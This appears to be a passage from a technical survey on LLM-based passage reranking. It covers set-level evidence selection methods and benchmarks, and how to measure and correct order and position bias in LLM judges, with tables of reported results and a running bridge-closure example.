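Suppose H is 2.1 without passages, 1.6 with passages A and D, and 0.7 with passages A and E. Then ΔH is −0.5 for the first set and −1.4 for the second, so the second set helps more.

This calculation requires the correct answer, so OptiSet uses it only to label training data. The trained selector, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learns to choose the set with the best label and to give the other sets probabilities that reflect their labels. In live use, it reads the question and passages and writes its selection.

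OptiSet had the highest accuracy on three of four benchmarks and tied with its own untrained version on MuSiQue. It used between 2.3 and 2.7 passages on average. Its leads were small. On HotpotQA it got 38.8% of 500 questions right, four questions more than Rank-R1, a reranker trained to reason, which got 38.0%. On Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, it beat the next best system by one question.

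These results also help to explain SetR's advantage. Here the rerankers kept three passages instead of five. A prompted version of SetR, without training, kept 3.45 on average and answered 37.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly, which was better than RankZephyr (33.6%) but worse than Rank-R1. So set selection doesn't clearly beat a good reranker when both keep about the same amount of text.

OptiSet often improved answers even though the passages it selected did not contain the correct answer more often. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that its passages work better in combination. The selector may instead have learned what suits one particular answering model, and the researchers acknowledge that different combinations may work better for other models.

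### A trained scorer for whole sets

Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, train small models to give any set a single score, so sets of different sizes can be compared directly.

The models learn to put recall first and precision second. Recall is the share of the needed passages that the set contains, and precision is the share of the set's passages that are needed. If the Ashford question needs A and E, the order includes:

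{A, E} > {A, E, C} > {A} > {A, C} > {C}

Recall comes first because a missing passage can make the question impossible to answer, while one unnecessary passage usually does less harm. But this rule depends on good labels. If the benchmark lists only A and E as needed, {D, E} has the same recall and precision as {A, C}, even though D and E together answer the whole question.

For training, Song and Lee take the correct set and spoil it by adding, removing or replacing passages. For each pair of sets, the training loss is

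max(0, margin − score of the better set + score of the worse set)

The loss is zero once the better set leads by the required margin.

A pool of 30 passages has more than a billion possible sets, so the search takes two stages. A fast model called ParaSet works from stored numerical representations of the passages. It scores each passage alone, keeps the best few, and tries adding each of the other passages to them, scoring the whole set each time. A slower model called SetCE then reads the full text of the most promising sets and picks one.

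Song and Lee compared this approach with two methods that use a large language model to find evidence. IRCoT alternates between reasoning and searching. The other method is a prompted selector in the style of SetR. All three used the same first search and the same answering model. The benchmark columns give the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average | Seconds to select evidence |
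|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 36.3 | 34.9 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 6.18 |
| Prompted selector | 43.8 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 25.4 | 2.10 |
| Set scorer plus passage reranker | 42.2 | 29.6 | 6.0 | 25.9 | 0.42 |

The prompted selector did best on HotpotQA, and IRCoT did best by a wide margin on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The set scorer had the highest average, but its lead is too small to mean much. However, it was five times as fast as the prompted selector and needed less than a quarter of the memory.

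The comparison favours the set scorer in one respect, because Song and Lee trained it on questions from these benchmarks but didn't train the prompted selector. The winning system also adds the top five passages from an ordinary trained reranker to the set scorer's selection, for an average of about seven passages in total. Without those five passages, the set scorer averages 22.9%, below both language-model methods. The ordinary reranker's top ten passages average 24.2%. A compact set therefore wasn't best here, probably because leaving out a needed passage hurt results more than including a few extra ones.

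The set scorer's advantage over ordinary reranking tended to grow with the share of needed passages that had little direct connection to the question. Suppose someone asks who owned the firm that made the cracked hanger. A names the firm, and another passage names its owner but never mentions Ashford, so that passage looks irrelevant until the model reads it with A.

### Comparing finished sets or their answers

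If there are only a few candidate sets, such as one from a reranker and one from SetR, a judge model can compare them side by side:

> Question: Why did the Ashford bridge close in 2019, and when did it reopen?
> Set 1: [text of A] [text of D]
> Set 2: [text of A] [text of E]
> For each part of the question, name the passage in each set that answers it, or write "none". Then reply with the set that supports the more complete answer.

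A model that has to fill in each part first should be less likely to overlook the missing date. In Schmidt and colleagues' HotpotQA check, the models chose well between pairs of documents, but they made only eight decisions.

The method only suits a shortlist. Even five passages form ten pairs, and comparing each pair with every other would take 45 comparisons. The sets should also be about the same length, because adding passages never removes a fact, so a judge asked about completeness will tend to favour the larger set. As with single passages, each comparison should be repeated with the order swapped.

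The alternative is to have the answering model write an answer from each set, then compare the answers. An answer based on A and D should lack the reopening date. Comparing answers is closer to what the user cares about, but it can hide differences between the sets. In Ju and colleagues' experiments with one first search, LANCER with the benchmark's sub-questions covered at least four percentage points more information than any other reranker, but the reports written from those passages gained only 1.3 points. The answering model may also supply the date from its training, which would make A and D look complete.

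### SetwiseEvalKit

SetwiseEvalKit, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues built at Tencent, scores sets on nine dimensions at three levels:

| Level | Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Relevance | Whether the document addresses what the question asks |
| Document | Authenticity | Whether its facts agree with the reference answer |
| Document | Quality | Whether it is clear and focused |
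| Set | Complementarity | Whether the documents together cover the key facts |
| Set | Redundancy | Whether they avoid repeating one another |
| Set | Conflict | Whether they avoid contradictions |
| Global | Completeness | Whether the set has every necessary fact |
| Global | Density | Whether useful text makes up most of each document |
| Global | Reachability | Whether the set alone supports every step to the answer |

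Reachability is another name for sufficiency. Higher scores are always better, so a high redundancy score means little repetition.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote yes/no rubric questions for each test question, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro merged them. This produced about 24,000 rubric questions for 2,061 short-answer questions and about 4,000 for 200 research questions. DeepSeek-V4 Pro then scored each set from 0 to 4 on every rubric question. Coverage is the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

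Three PhD-level experts checked the rubric questions for 50 test questions of each kind. They considered about 70% of the merged rubric questions highly useful for telling good sets from bad ones, compared with 37% of GPT-5.1's and 43% of Gemini's.

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 rerankers. On the short-answer questions SetR had the best overall coverage, at just under 46%. The table compares it with the first search alone and with ReasonRank, the best reranker that always returned five documents:

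| | First search | ReasonRank | SetR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document level (average) | 16.3 | 19.2 | 33.4 |
| Complementarity | 18.3 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| Redundancy | 71.6 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| Conflict | 92.9 | 94.5 | 92.9 |
| Completeness | 46.6 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| Density | 20.1 | 21.4 | 24.6 |
| Reachability | 29.6 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| Overall | 36.4 | 41.0 | 45.9 |

Every reranker scored above 92% on conflict, but so did the first search alone, and a set can avoid contradictions without being useful. Complementarity scores never exceeded about 28%, which supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that current rerankers are better at filtering documents than at combining them.

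SetR scores 4.8 points higher than ReasonRank, but 4.7 of those points come from the document level, where scores are averaged over the documents in the set. This favours small sets, and SetR returned fewer than three documents on average. If a question has only two useful documents, a set of five can't score above 40% for relevance even if it includes both. SetR and ReasonRank are almost level on complementarity and reachability, so SetR's lead doesn't show that it combines documents better.

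For the research questions, an agent searched several times, and a reranker chose documents after each search. ReasonRank scored highest, at 38.2%. SetR scored 36.2%, barely more than search without reranking (36.1%).

The complementarity scores also don't seem entirely consistent. In one published example, about an episode of *The Office*, two documents each contained the answer, and their set scored only 1 out of 4 because either document was enough. In another, about British sports cars, one document contained everything needed, yet the set scored 4 out of 4.

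### Does coverage predict better answers?

Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between a system's coverage on the short-answer questions and the quality of the answers written from its documents (p = 0.0013). They present this as evidence that the benchmark is credible.

Although they tested 12 rerankers, that p-value corresponds to a sample of only eight systems. The paper also gives answer scores for eight systems (seven rerankers and the first search alone). With a sample of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.61 to 0.99.

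The correlation also depends heavily on the systems at the extremes. The first search had the lowest coverage and the worst answers, as measured by F1, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference. SetR had the highest coverage and much better answers than the first search. The five rerankers that always returned five documents were within one percentage point of one another on coverage. Of these, ReasonRank had the highest coverage but only the fourth-best answers, and the best answers came from Rearank, which ranked fourth on coverage. The benchmark may distinguish a good system from a poor one, but there is no sign that it can be used to choose between similar ones.

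For the research questions, the correlation between coverage and answer quality is about −0.1 in the published scores of the same eight systems. ReasonRank had the best coverage but below-average answers, and SetR had the best answers despite below-average coverage.

The results for individual dimensions are a further problem. On the short-answer questions, answer quality correlated with relevance (0.94), document quality (0.90), authenticity (0.88) and density (0.83). Its correlations with complementarity (0.51), redundancy (0.63), conflict (0.23), completeness (0.52) and reachability (0.43) were not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues explain that current rerankers differ too little on the set-level dimensions to reveal a relationship. That is plausible, but it means the headline correlation is mainly evidence for judging individual documents well. It provides little evidence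 on whether measuring how documents work together is useful.

Finally, the rubric-writing models were given the reference answer. A set that states the answer will do well on many of the rubric questions and will also make the question easy for the answering model, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. Using the reference answer is reasonable for grading systems on a benchmark, where someone already knows it, but it is a much bigger problem for choosing evidence.

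### Rubric4Setwise

Jiang and colleagues also use the rubric questions to select documents. Their method, Rubric4Setwise, gives them to Qwen3-8B along with the test question and the candidate documents, and requires no training. The model then follows these steps:

1. For each rubric question, list the documents that satisfy it, or write "NOT FOUND".
2. Choose the smallest set that satisfies all the rubric questions. Each document must satisfy at least one that the others don't.
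3. If no document satisfies a rubric question, include the closest match.

On the short-answer questions, Rubric4Setwise had an F1 of 29.3 with 2.66 documents, and SetR had 28.7 with 2.75. On the research questions, their answers scored almost the same (70.57 and 70.54), but Rubric4Setwise used about 21 documents per question and SetR used about 29.

However, the selector sees rubric questions written from the reference answer. For the question about *The Office*, one rubric question is whether the documents state that the episode is called "The Negotiation", which is the answer. For the Ashford bridge, the equivalent would be "Does the set state that a cracked hanger caused the closure?" Nobody could write that question before finding A. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are an upper bound and don't describe a method that could be deployed.

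A usable version would need criteria such as "Does the set state why the bridge closed?", which can be written from the original question alone. Jiang and colleagues didn't test such a version. LANCER's coverage fell by 4 to 12 percentage points when a model wrote the sub-questions from the request alone, so working without the answer could reduce performance substantially. But SetR also identifies the required information from the question alone, and it performed nearly as well as Rubric4Setwise. The two selectors use different underlying models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of seeing the answer, but it suggests the advantage may be modest for short questions.

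The "NOT FOUND" step would work just as well with rubric questions written from the question alone. If the first search had missed E, the model would find no passage with the reopening date, and the system could search again instead of passing A and D along.

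## Order effects when two passages are compared

A judge model may choose passage A over passage D when A comes first in the prompt, then choose D over A when D comes first. The passages haven't changed, so something other than their content decided at least one of the choices. A single call can't reveal this, because either answer alone looks like an ordinary preference.

### The swap test

The swap test takes a sample of pairs and gives each one to the judge model twice:

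1. Put one passage first and ask which is better.
2. Reverse the order, change nothing else in the prompt, and ask again in a new conversation.
3. Translate each reply from a position into a passage. "First" means A in one call and D in the other.
4. Count the pair as one of the four results below.

| Reply with A first | Reply with D first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second | Stable verdict for A |
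| Second | First | Stable verdict for D |
| First | First | Flip towards the first place |
| Second | Second | Flip towards the second place |

A program that skips the third step gets the test backwards. A judge that always replies "First" would then look perfectly consistent.

Some verdicts change after a swap only because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Running the original prompt again, with the passages in the same order, shows how often this happens. If 5% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 25% change after a swap, order is responsible for most of the changes seen after the swap.

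### Position bias and order inconsistency

The counts give two different measures. Position bias is the judge's average lean towards one place, and order inconsistency is the share of pairs that flip. If N pairs include F flips towards the first place and S towards the second,

position bias = (F − S) / 2N

order inconsistency = (F + S) / N

The first formula is the share of all calls in which the first place wins, minus 0.5. A stable pair gives one win to each place, so only flips affect it. Here are three invented judges, each with 100 pairs:

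| Stable verdicts | Flips to first | Flips to second | Position bias | Order inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40% |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 10% |

The judge in the top row has no lean, but 40% of its verdicts depend on the order. The judge in the bottom row has a lean but is much more reliable, so anyone who measured only the lean would pick the wrong judge. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports a similar result for lists of recommendations, where giving items more even exposure across positions doesn't necessarily make preferences between pairs stable.

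A hundred pairs is enough for a rough estimate. If 40 of them flip, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 31% to 50%.

### Correcting for order with probabilities

If the model provides probabilities, a program can estimate what the verdict would have been without the order effect. Suppose the probability of choosing A over D is 0.80 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is also the scale of Bradley–Terry strengths:

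- A first: ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39
- A second: ln(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.41

Now assume that the first place adds a fixed advantage to the log-odds of whichever passage is there. Then

preference for A + advantage = 1.39

preference for A − advantage = −0.41

Half the sum is 0.49, which is the preference for A without the order effect and corresponds to a probability of about 0.62. Half the difference is 0.90, which is the first-place advantage. With that advantage, the judge would choose the first of two equally good passages about 71% of the time.

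Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that testing both orders is necessary and sufficient to separate the model's preference from the order effect. If A is shown only in first place, a 0.80 probability of choosing it could mean a strong preference for A and no order effect, or no preference and a strong order effect. Their parameters are half the size of the ones here because they write the formula differently.

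Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.60, nearly the same as the log-odds method. The methods differ more when one reply is close to certain. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, the simple average is about 0.70 and the log-odds method gives 0.89. The log-odds method therefore depends heavily on whether the model's near-certainty is justified.

### Requiring both orders to agree

Alternatively, under Qin and colleagues' rule, a passage wins only if the model prefers it in both orders. In the example, the model prefers whichever passage comes first, so the pair is a tie.

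| | Averaging the log-odds | Requiring agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the example | A, with a probability of 0.62 | Tie |
| Ties in general | Almost none | Every flip |
| Calls per pair | Two | Two |
| What the model must return | Probabilities | Text is enough |

The agreement rule is more cautious, but it can leave many comparisons undecided. In *WARP* (2026), which compares generated answers rather than passages, the rule produced ties in 46% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and in up to 71% with DeepSeek v3.2. A sort with this many ties needs another way to order the tied passages, such as their order in the first search.

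These ties don't always mean that the passages are equally good. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024), which separates order flips from cycles, notes that human graders gave some tied passages different grades.

A forced choice also hides real ties. Suppose a judge picks A in 60% of forced choices. If ties were allowed, it might never choose one, or it might choose a tie half the time, A 30% of the time and B 20%. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these cases. In their simulation, the estimated probability of a tie was still about ten percentage points too low after 1,000 pairs, but the error disappeared when the evaluators could reply "tie". For A and E in the Ashford pool, which answer different halves of the question, "tie" is probably the most sensible reply.

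### Flips between passages with different grades

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often models overrate passages and whether comparing passages avoids the problem. They ran the swap test on four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using passages that NIST assessors had graded for the TREC 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks.

When these models graded passages one at a time from 0 to 3, 45–67% of their grades were higher than the human grades and 5–12% were lower. This overrating doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between passages, so the pairwise results are a separate test.

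For each question, Yu and colleagues divided the passages into three groups: "best" (the highest grade given for that question), "acceptable" (relevant, but with a lower grade) and "unacceptable" (not relevant). They sampled 20 pairs from each combination of groups and treated the passage from the higher group as the correct choice. The models judged each pair in both orders and couldn't reply "tie".

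| Model | Year | Right in both orders | Flipped | Wrong in both orders | Right when stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2019 | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2019 | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 2019 | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2019 | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2020 | 53.8% | 39.9% | 6.3% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2020 | 60.0% | 23.8% | 10.2% | 85.5% |
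| Mistral-7B | 2020 | 61.4% | 30.4% | 8.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2020 | 54.4% | 41.5% | 4.0% | 93.1% |

The published flip rates range from about 24% to 45%. The lowest, for Llama in 2020, may be a misprint, because the three outcomes in that row add up to 94%, while those in every other row add up to 100%. A flip rate of 29.8% would bring the total to 100%.

These rates are high, considering that the human grades differed in every pair. Tossing a coin for each call would produce flips in 50% of pairs, with 25% right in both orders and 25% wrong in both. Qwen's flip rate in 2019 was close to 50%, but it was wrong in both orders for only 4% of pairs, so it was clearly responding to the passages as well as to their order.

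When swapping the order of two passages changes the model's verdict, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so a single call in a random order would have been right roughly 72–77% of the time. Asking in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree raises accuracy to 85–93%, but leaves a large share of pairs undecided.

Qwen changed its verdict most often when the two passages were swapped, but it was also the most accurate when its verdict stayed the same. Llama changed its verdict least often in both years but had the most wrong verdicts that stayed the same after the swap. A low rate of changed verdicts therefore isn't enough to choose a judge.

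The models flipped more often when the passages' grades were closer, as with "best" and "acceptable", but they still flipped in nearly a third of cases when one passage was "best" and the other "unacceptable".

The models' confidence was almost no help in finding the errors. When the verdict was the same in both orders, average confidence was between 0.974 and 0.989 for correct verdicts and between 0.946 and 0.981 for wrong ones. In about 75% of the pairs where the verdict changed with the order, confidence was above 0.95 both times.

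Yu and colleagues treat a flip as a sign that the model considers the passages equally relevant, and they count it as overrating the worse one. That interpretation is debatable, because an indifferent model should give each passage a probability near 0.5, not give 0.95 to one and then, when the order is swapped, 0.95 to the other. Flips this confident look more like a strong order effect. The paper doesn't report which position the flips favoured, so readers can't calculate how strongly the model leans toward either one.

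The high confidence is also a problem for the log-odds correction. Suppose the model gives passage A a probability of 0.99 when A comes first and 0.04 when A comes second. The correction gives A a preference of 0.67, only because the model was 99% confident in A in one order and 96% confident in its rival in the other. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether such small differences favour the better passage. Until someone checks this on labelled pairs, the agreement rule is safer.

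### Audits on chatbot answers and summaries

The largest audit of order effects covers more capable models, but it uses chatbot answers, not passages. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the lean of 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations. They also measured flips for 17 of the judges, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows nine of the judges:

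| Judge | Lean, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
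| Qwen3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 had the same tiny bias toward one position, but Kimi changed its choice more than twice as often when the order of the passages was swapped. Minimax M2.7 changed its choice almost as often as Qwen3 8B, although its position bias was only about a tenth as large.

The leans are only a rough guide. They are absolute values, so they don't show which place a judge favoured. With forced choices, the lean can't be more than half the flip rate, but five of the eight judges with both figures exceed that limit. One possible reason is that MT-Bench allows ties, which could push the first place's share of wins below 0.5 even if the judge has no preference for either place. The two measures also come from separate runs.

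Norman and colleagues found that repeating the same prompt cannot replace swapping the order of the options. Qwen3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges on MT-Bench (0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges.

Harder pairs usually produced more flips. The average rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped slightly less. All of these figures are for models with their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so they may not apply to a judge that reasons at length before it chooses. (The audit also found very little bias towards longer answers.)

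Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries. The judges could reply "tie", so a verdict could also change from a win in one order to a tie in the other:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Second place both times | First place both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |

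Order effects can favour the second position. When shown pairs of summaries in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the model's bias implies that it would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time.

In Norman and colleagues' audit, the same model changed its verdict on only 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs. The difference may be partly due to the prompts, since Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Norman and colleagues also collected the judges' reasoning. It may also be due to the texts, since summaries of the same article are probably more alike than two chatbot answers. Neither study isolates the cause, but the gap is so large that the flip rate on one task is little use for predicting the rate on another.

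### Close pairs and the direction of flips

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, examined how flips depend on the difference in quality. They had six models compare 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. Human ratings showed which pairs were close. These are the results for three of the models:

| Judge | Texts | Stable, all pairs | Stable, closest quarter | Stable, furthest quarter | Flips that went to first place |
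|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | School texts | 84% | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Essays | 83% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | School texts | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 100% |

When swapping the two passages changed GPT-5.4-mini's choice, the model had almost always picked the first passage both times on school texts and the second both times on essays. Because the direction of the bias varied with the kind of text, a correction estimated on one kind could make the results worse on another.

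Brocai and Becker argue that overall flip rates make judges look worse than they are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, either text in a close pair is nearly as likely to win, and reversing the verdict hardly changes the ranking. A flip between two very different texts is much stronger evidence of a mistake. Across the 12 combinations of model and text type, stability on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with how well the final ranking matched the human one. For stability on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56 and not statistically significant, though 12 points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

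Gemma-3-4B was the most extreme case, choosing whichever text came first in 78% of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one. GPT-5.4-nano's choice changed with the order in only 22% of pairs, but its correlation was almost the same, at 0.69. Every pair appeared in both orders, so Gemma's preference for the first text cancelled out, and the few pairs where its choice stayed the same were enough to put the texts in roughly the right order.

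This is a good argument for judging a ranking by its overall quality, but it is less reassuring for selecting evidence, where the final choice is often between close candidates. A and D are such a pair, and if a search system has room for only one of them, that comparison has to be right.

Other tests of recent models also show that flip rates depend on what the judge has to decide. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 compared answers that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the answers changed 13.1% of its overall verdicts in one condition, but 51.6% of its verdicts on one individual criterion. Its overall preferences showed no clear lean, unlike in Norman and colleagues' audit.

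*FiRE* (2026) had models compare translations on three criteria and found that more than 30% of the separate verdicts changed when the translations were shown in the opposite order. The combined results of two judges changed by less than one percentage point, but an overall score can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in opposite directions.

There is less evidence about how newer models compare passages. Schmidt and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B on the same TREC collections as Yu and colleagues. Their tournament matched the order given by NIST's assessors for 87.4% of differently graded pairs from 2019 and 82.8% from 2020. The tournament repeated and reversed its prompts, which would have cancelled out much of any order effect, so this isn't a swap test. The results do show that a newer model can order these passages fairly well when a program combines enough judgements.

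Comparisons of retrieved documents are also less reliable when the documents rank close together. In *SABER-Math* (2026), a pairwise judge agreed with people on 78.0% of 200 pairs of mathematical documents, and on 86.3% of the pairs that were at least 50 places apart in the final ranking.

### Avoiding the second call

To save time, Wu and colleagues switched to comparing each pair of passages in only one order, always starting with the passage that the initial search had ranked lower. They expected this to partly offset the model's tendency to choose the passage shown first.

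Always showing the lower-ranked passage first doesn't remove the bias, but it makes the effect predictable. A judge biased towards the first position will promote lower-ranked passages too often, while one biased towards the second will mostly keep the original ranking. A judge as biased towards the second position as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on the summaries would hardly rerank anything.

Another option is to estimate the order effect from all the comparisons together. *DIAL* (2026) adds it to the Bradley–Terry model, an idea that the paper traces to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. In its simplest form, with *b* as the first-place advantage, the formula becomes

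P(i beats j when i comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + b)))

A program can then compare each pair once, in a random order, and fit *b* along with the strengths. This assumes that the advantage is about the same for every pair. The method is reasonable for ranking a large pool, but it can't show whether a particular verdict would have flipped if the order had been reversed.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to predict whether a model will change its choice on a given pair when the passages are swapped. It trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity during the first call, when the model judges the pair in one order. Most users of commercial models don't have access to that activity, so they can't use the method.

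Without such a predictor, the second call is most useful for close candidates near the top of the ranking, which in the Ashford pool are A and D. If swapping their order changes the verdict, a program can treat them as tied and choose A because it is more authoritative. A changed verdict on B and C doesn't matter, because neither passage should reach the answering model.

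## Order effects in longer lists

A single swap covers both possible orders of two passages, but twenty passages have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so any test of a listwise judgement can only sample them. Order effects also tend to be stronger in lists. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) rates sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise methods and high for listwise methods.

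### Why lists are harder

The judge model normally receives passages in the order the first search ranked them, which puts many of the good ones near the top. A model that favours passages early in the list will then look accurate partly because the first search ranked them well. *ResRank* reports that its reranker's average score on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks on varied subjects, fell by more than six points when the reranker received the search results in reverse order.

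*ResRank* argues that order effects matter little in practice because real searches already return passages in a roughly sensible order. That is a fair point about average scores, but a reranker is meant to correct the search, and it is most useful for good passages that the search placed low. If the search put E last in the Ashford pool because the council notice calls the bridge "the crossing", a preference for early places would count against the only passage with the reopening date.

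Some systems start without a relevance order. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: news services that list articles by time, and searches that merge results from several sources without a common score.

The surrounding program can add to order effects. When a listwise reply leaves out some passages, the program usually appends them in their input order, which makes the output resemble the input even though the model did not rank those passages.

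Sliding windows have a similar effect. With 100 passages, windows of 20 and steps of 10, a passage that starts in last place must rank in the top half of eight windows before it reaches the final one. If it has a 98% chance each time, its chance of getting through all eight is 85%. A passage that starts in first place appears only in the final window.

### Two tests

The placement test moves one known good passage through the list:

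1. Choose questions for which people have labelled one passage in the list as relevant.
2. Put that passage first, leave the others in a fixed order, and record where the model ranks it.
3. Repeat with the passage in second place, third place and so on.
4. Plot the ranking score against the starting place. If position doesn't matter, the line is flat.

Testing a good passage in every starting position of a 20-passage list takes 20 model calls per question. This directly measures how much a bad starting position worsens the results, but it requires relevance labels and tests only one good passage at a time.

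The shuffle test doesn't need labels. A program shuffles the list many times and counts how often the passage in each input place reaches the top k of the K passages. Random shuffling gives every passage the same chance of every place, so if input order has no effect, each place should produce a top-k result in k/K of the shuffles. That is 40% for the top two of the five Ashford passages and 20% for the top five of 25. With 100 questions and 20 shuffles each, every place has 2,000 observations, and a result of 20% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

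These shares are called exposure, and they measure the average lean towards certain places. The same shuffles also show how much the rankings agree, usually measured with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in a different order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 for exactly opposite ones. The share of pairs that change order between two rankings is (1 − τ)/2, so with a τ of 0.6, 20% of pairs change order.

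Both tests can mix the effect of a passage's position with the effect of its label, because the first passage in a prompt is usually also labeled [1]. *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two effects by moving the passages while the labels stay in place, then reassigning the labels without moving the passages.

### DebiasFirst

DebiasFirst (Qiao et al., April 2026) is a 7-billion-parameter reranker trained to be less sensitive to the order of the passages. It builds on FIRST, which ranks passages by the model's scores for their identifiers.

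Qiao and colleagues propose that position bias comes from the architecture of language models and from unbalanced training data. A common way of encoding position weakens attention between distant parts of a text, and earlier research found that the first tokens attract a lot of attention even when they mean little. In MS MARCO, passages near the top of the search results are much more likely to be relevant, so a model trained on those lists can learn to favour early positions as well as relevant passages.

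For the placement test, they took questions from MS MARCO and the first 20 results of a search model called Contriever. They moved the relevant passage through places 1 to 20. Three existing rerankers, RankZephyr, FIRST and ListT5, did worse when it came later in the list, while DebiasFirst's scores stayed nearly level. But DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was in the first three places, and worse than FIRST and ListT5 when it was in the first four. (The paper plots these results without giving the numbers.)

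This loss occurs because a bias towards early places helps the model get the right answer when the good passage is already near the top. Removing the bias removes that advantage, so the change is most useful when the first search is often wrong.

DebiasFirst's training differs from FIRST's in two ways. The first is a more even set of orders. A program shuffles the passages for each question, divides them into groups, and rotates the groups to produce several lists. With the Ashford passages and groups of one, the lists might be:

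- C, A, E, B, D
- A, E, B, D, C
- E, B, D, C, A
- B, D, C, A, E
- D, C, A, E, B

Every passage appears once in every place, which random shuffling achieves only on average.

The second change is a reweighted loss. Qiao and colleagues first had FIRST rank 3,000 lists of 20 passages in ten orders each. From these 30,000 rankings they calculated how often a passage moved from each input place to each output place. This frequency is called a propensity. During training, the penalty for putting two passages in the wrong order is divided by both of their propensities:

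weighted penalty = ordinary penalty / (propensity of the first passage's move × propensity of the second's)

Suppose FIRST gives the top rank to the passage listed in place 1 in 12% of lists, but to the passage in place 20 in only 3%. Without position bias, both figures would be 5%. Inverse propensity scoring would then give a training example four times as much weight if its best passage starts in place 20 rather than place 1, other things being equal. The method comes from research on search clicks, where people click on high results partly because of their position.

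The table shows average nDCG@10 on ten datasets, with Contriever as the first search:

| Reranker | Search order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ListT5 | 0.491 | 0.488 |
| RankZephyr | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| FIRST | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.524 | 0.520 |

DebiasFirst had the highest average in both conditions, so removing the bias didn't reduce accuracy overall. It scored lower than FIRST on two of the ten datasets, including MS MARCO, the source of its training questions. With BM25 as the first search, DebiasFirst averaged 0.501 and FIRST averaged 0.490.

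Qiao and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the changes:

| Training | Search order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in search order only | 0.502 | 0.403 |
| Random shuffles | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| Rotated groups | 0.519 | 0.519 |
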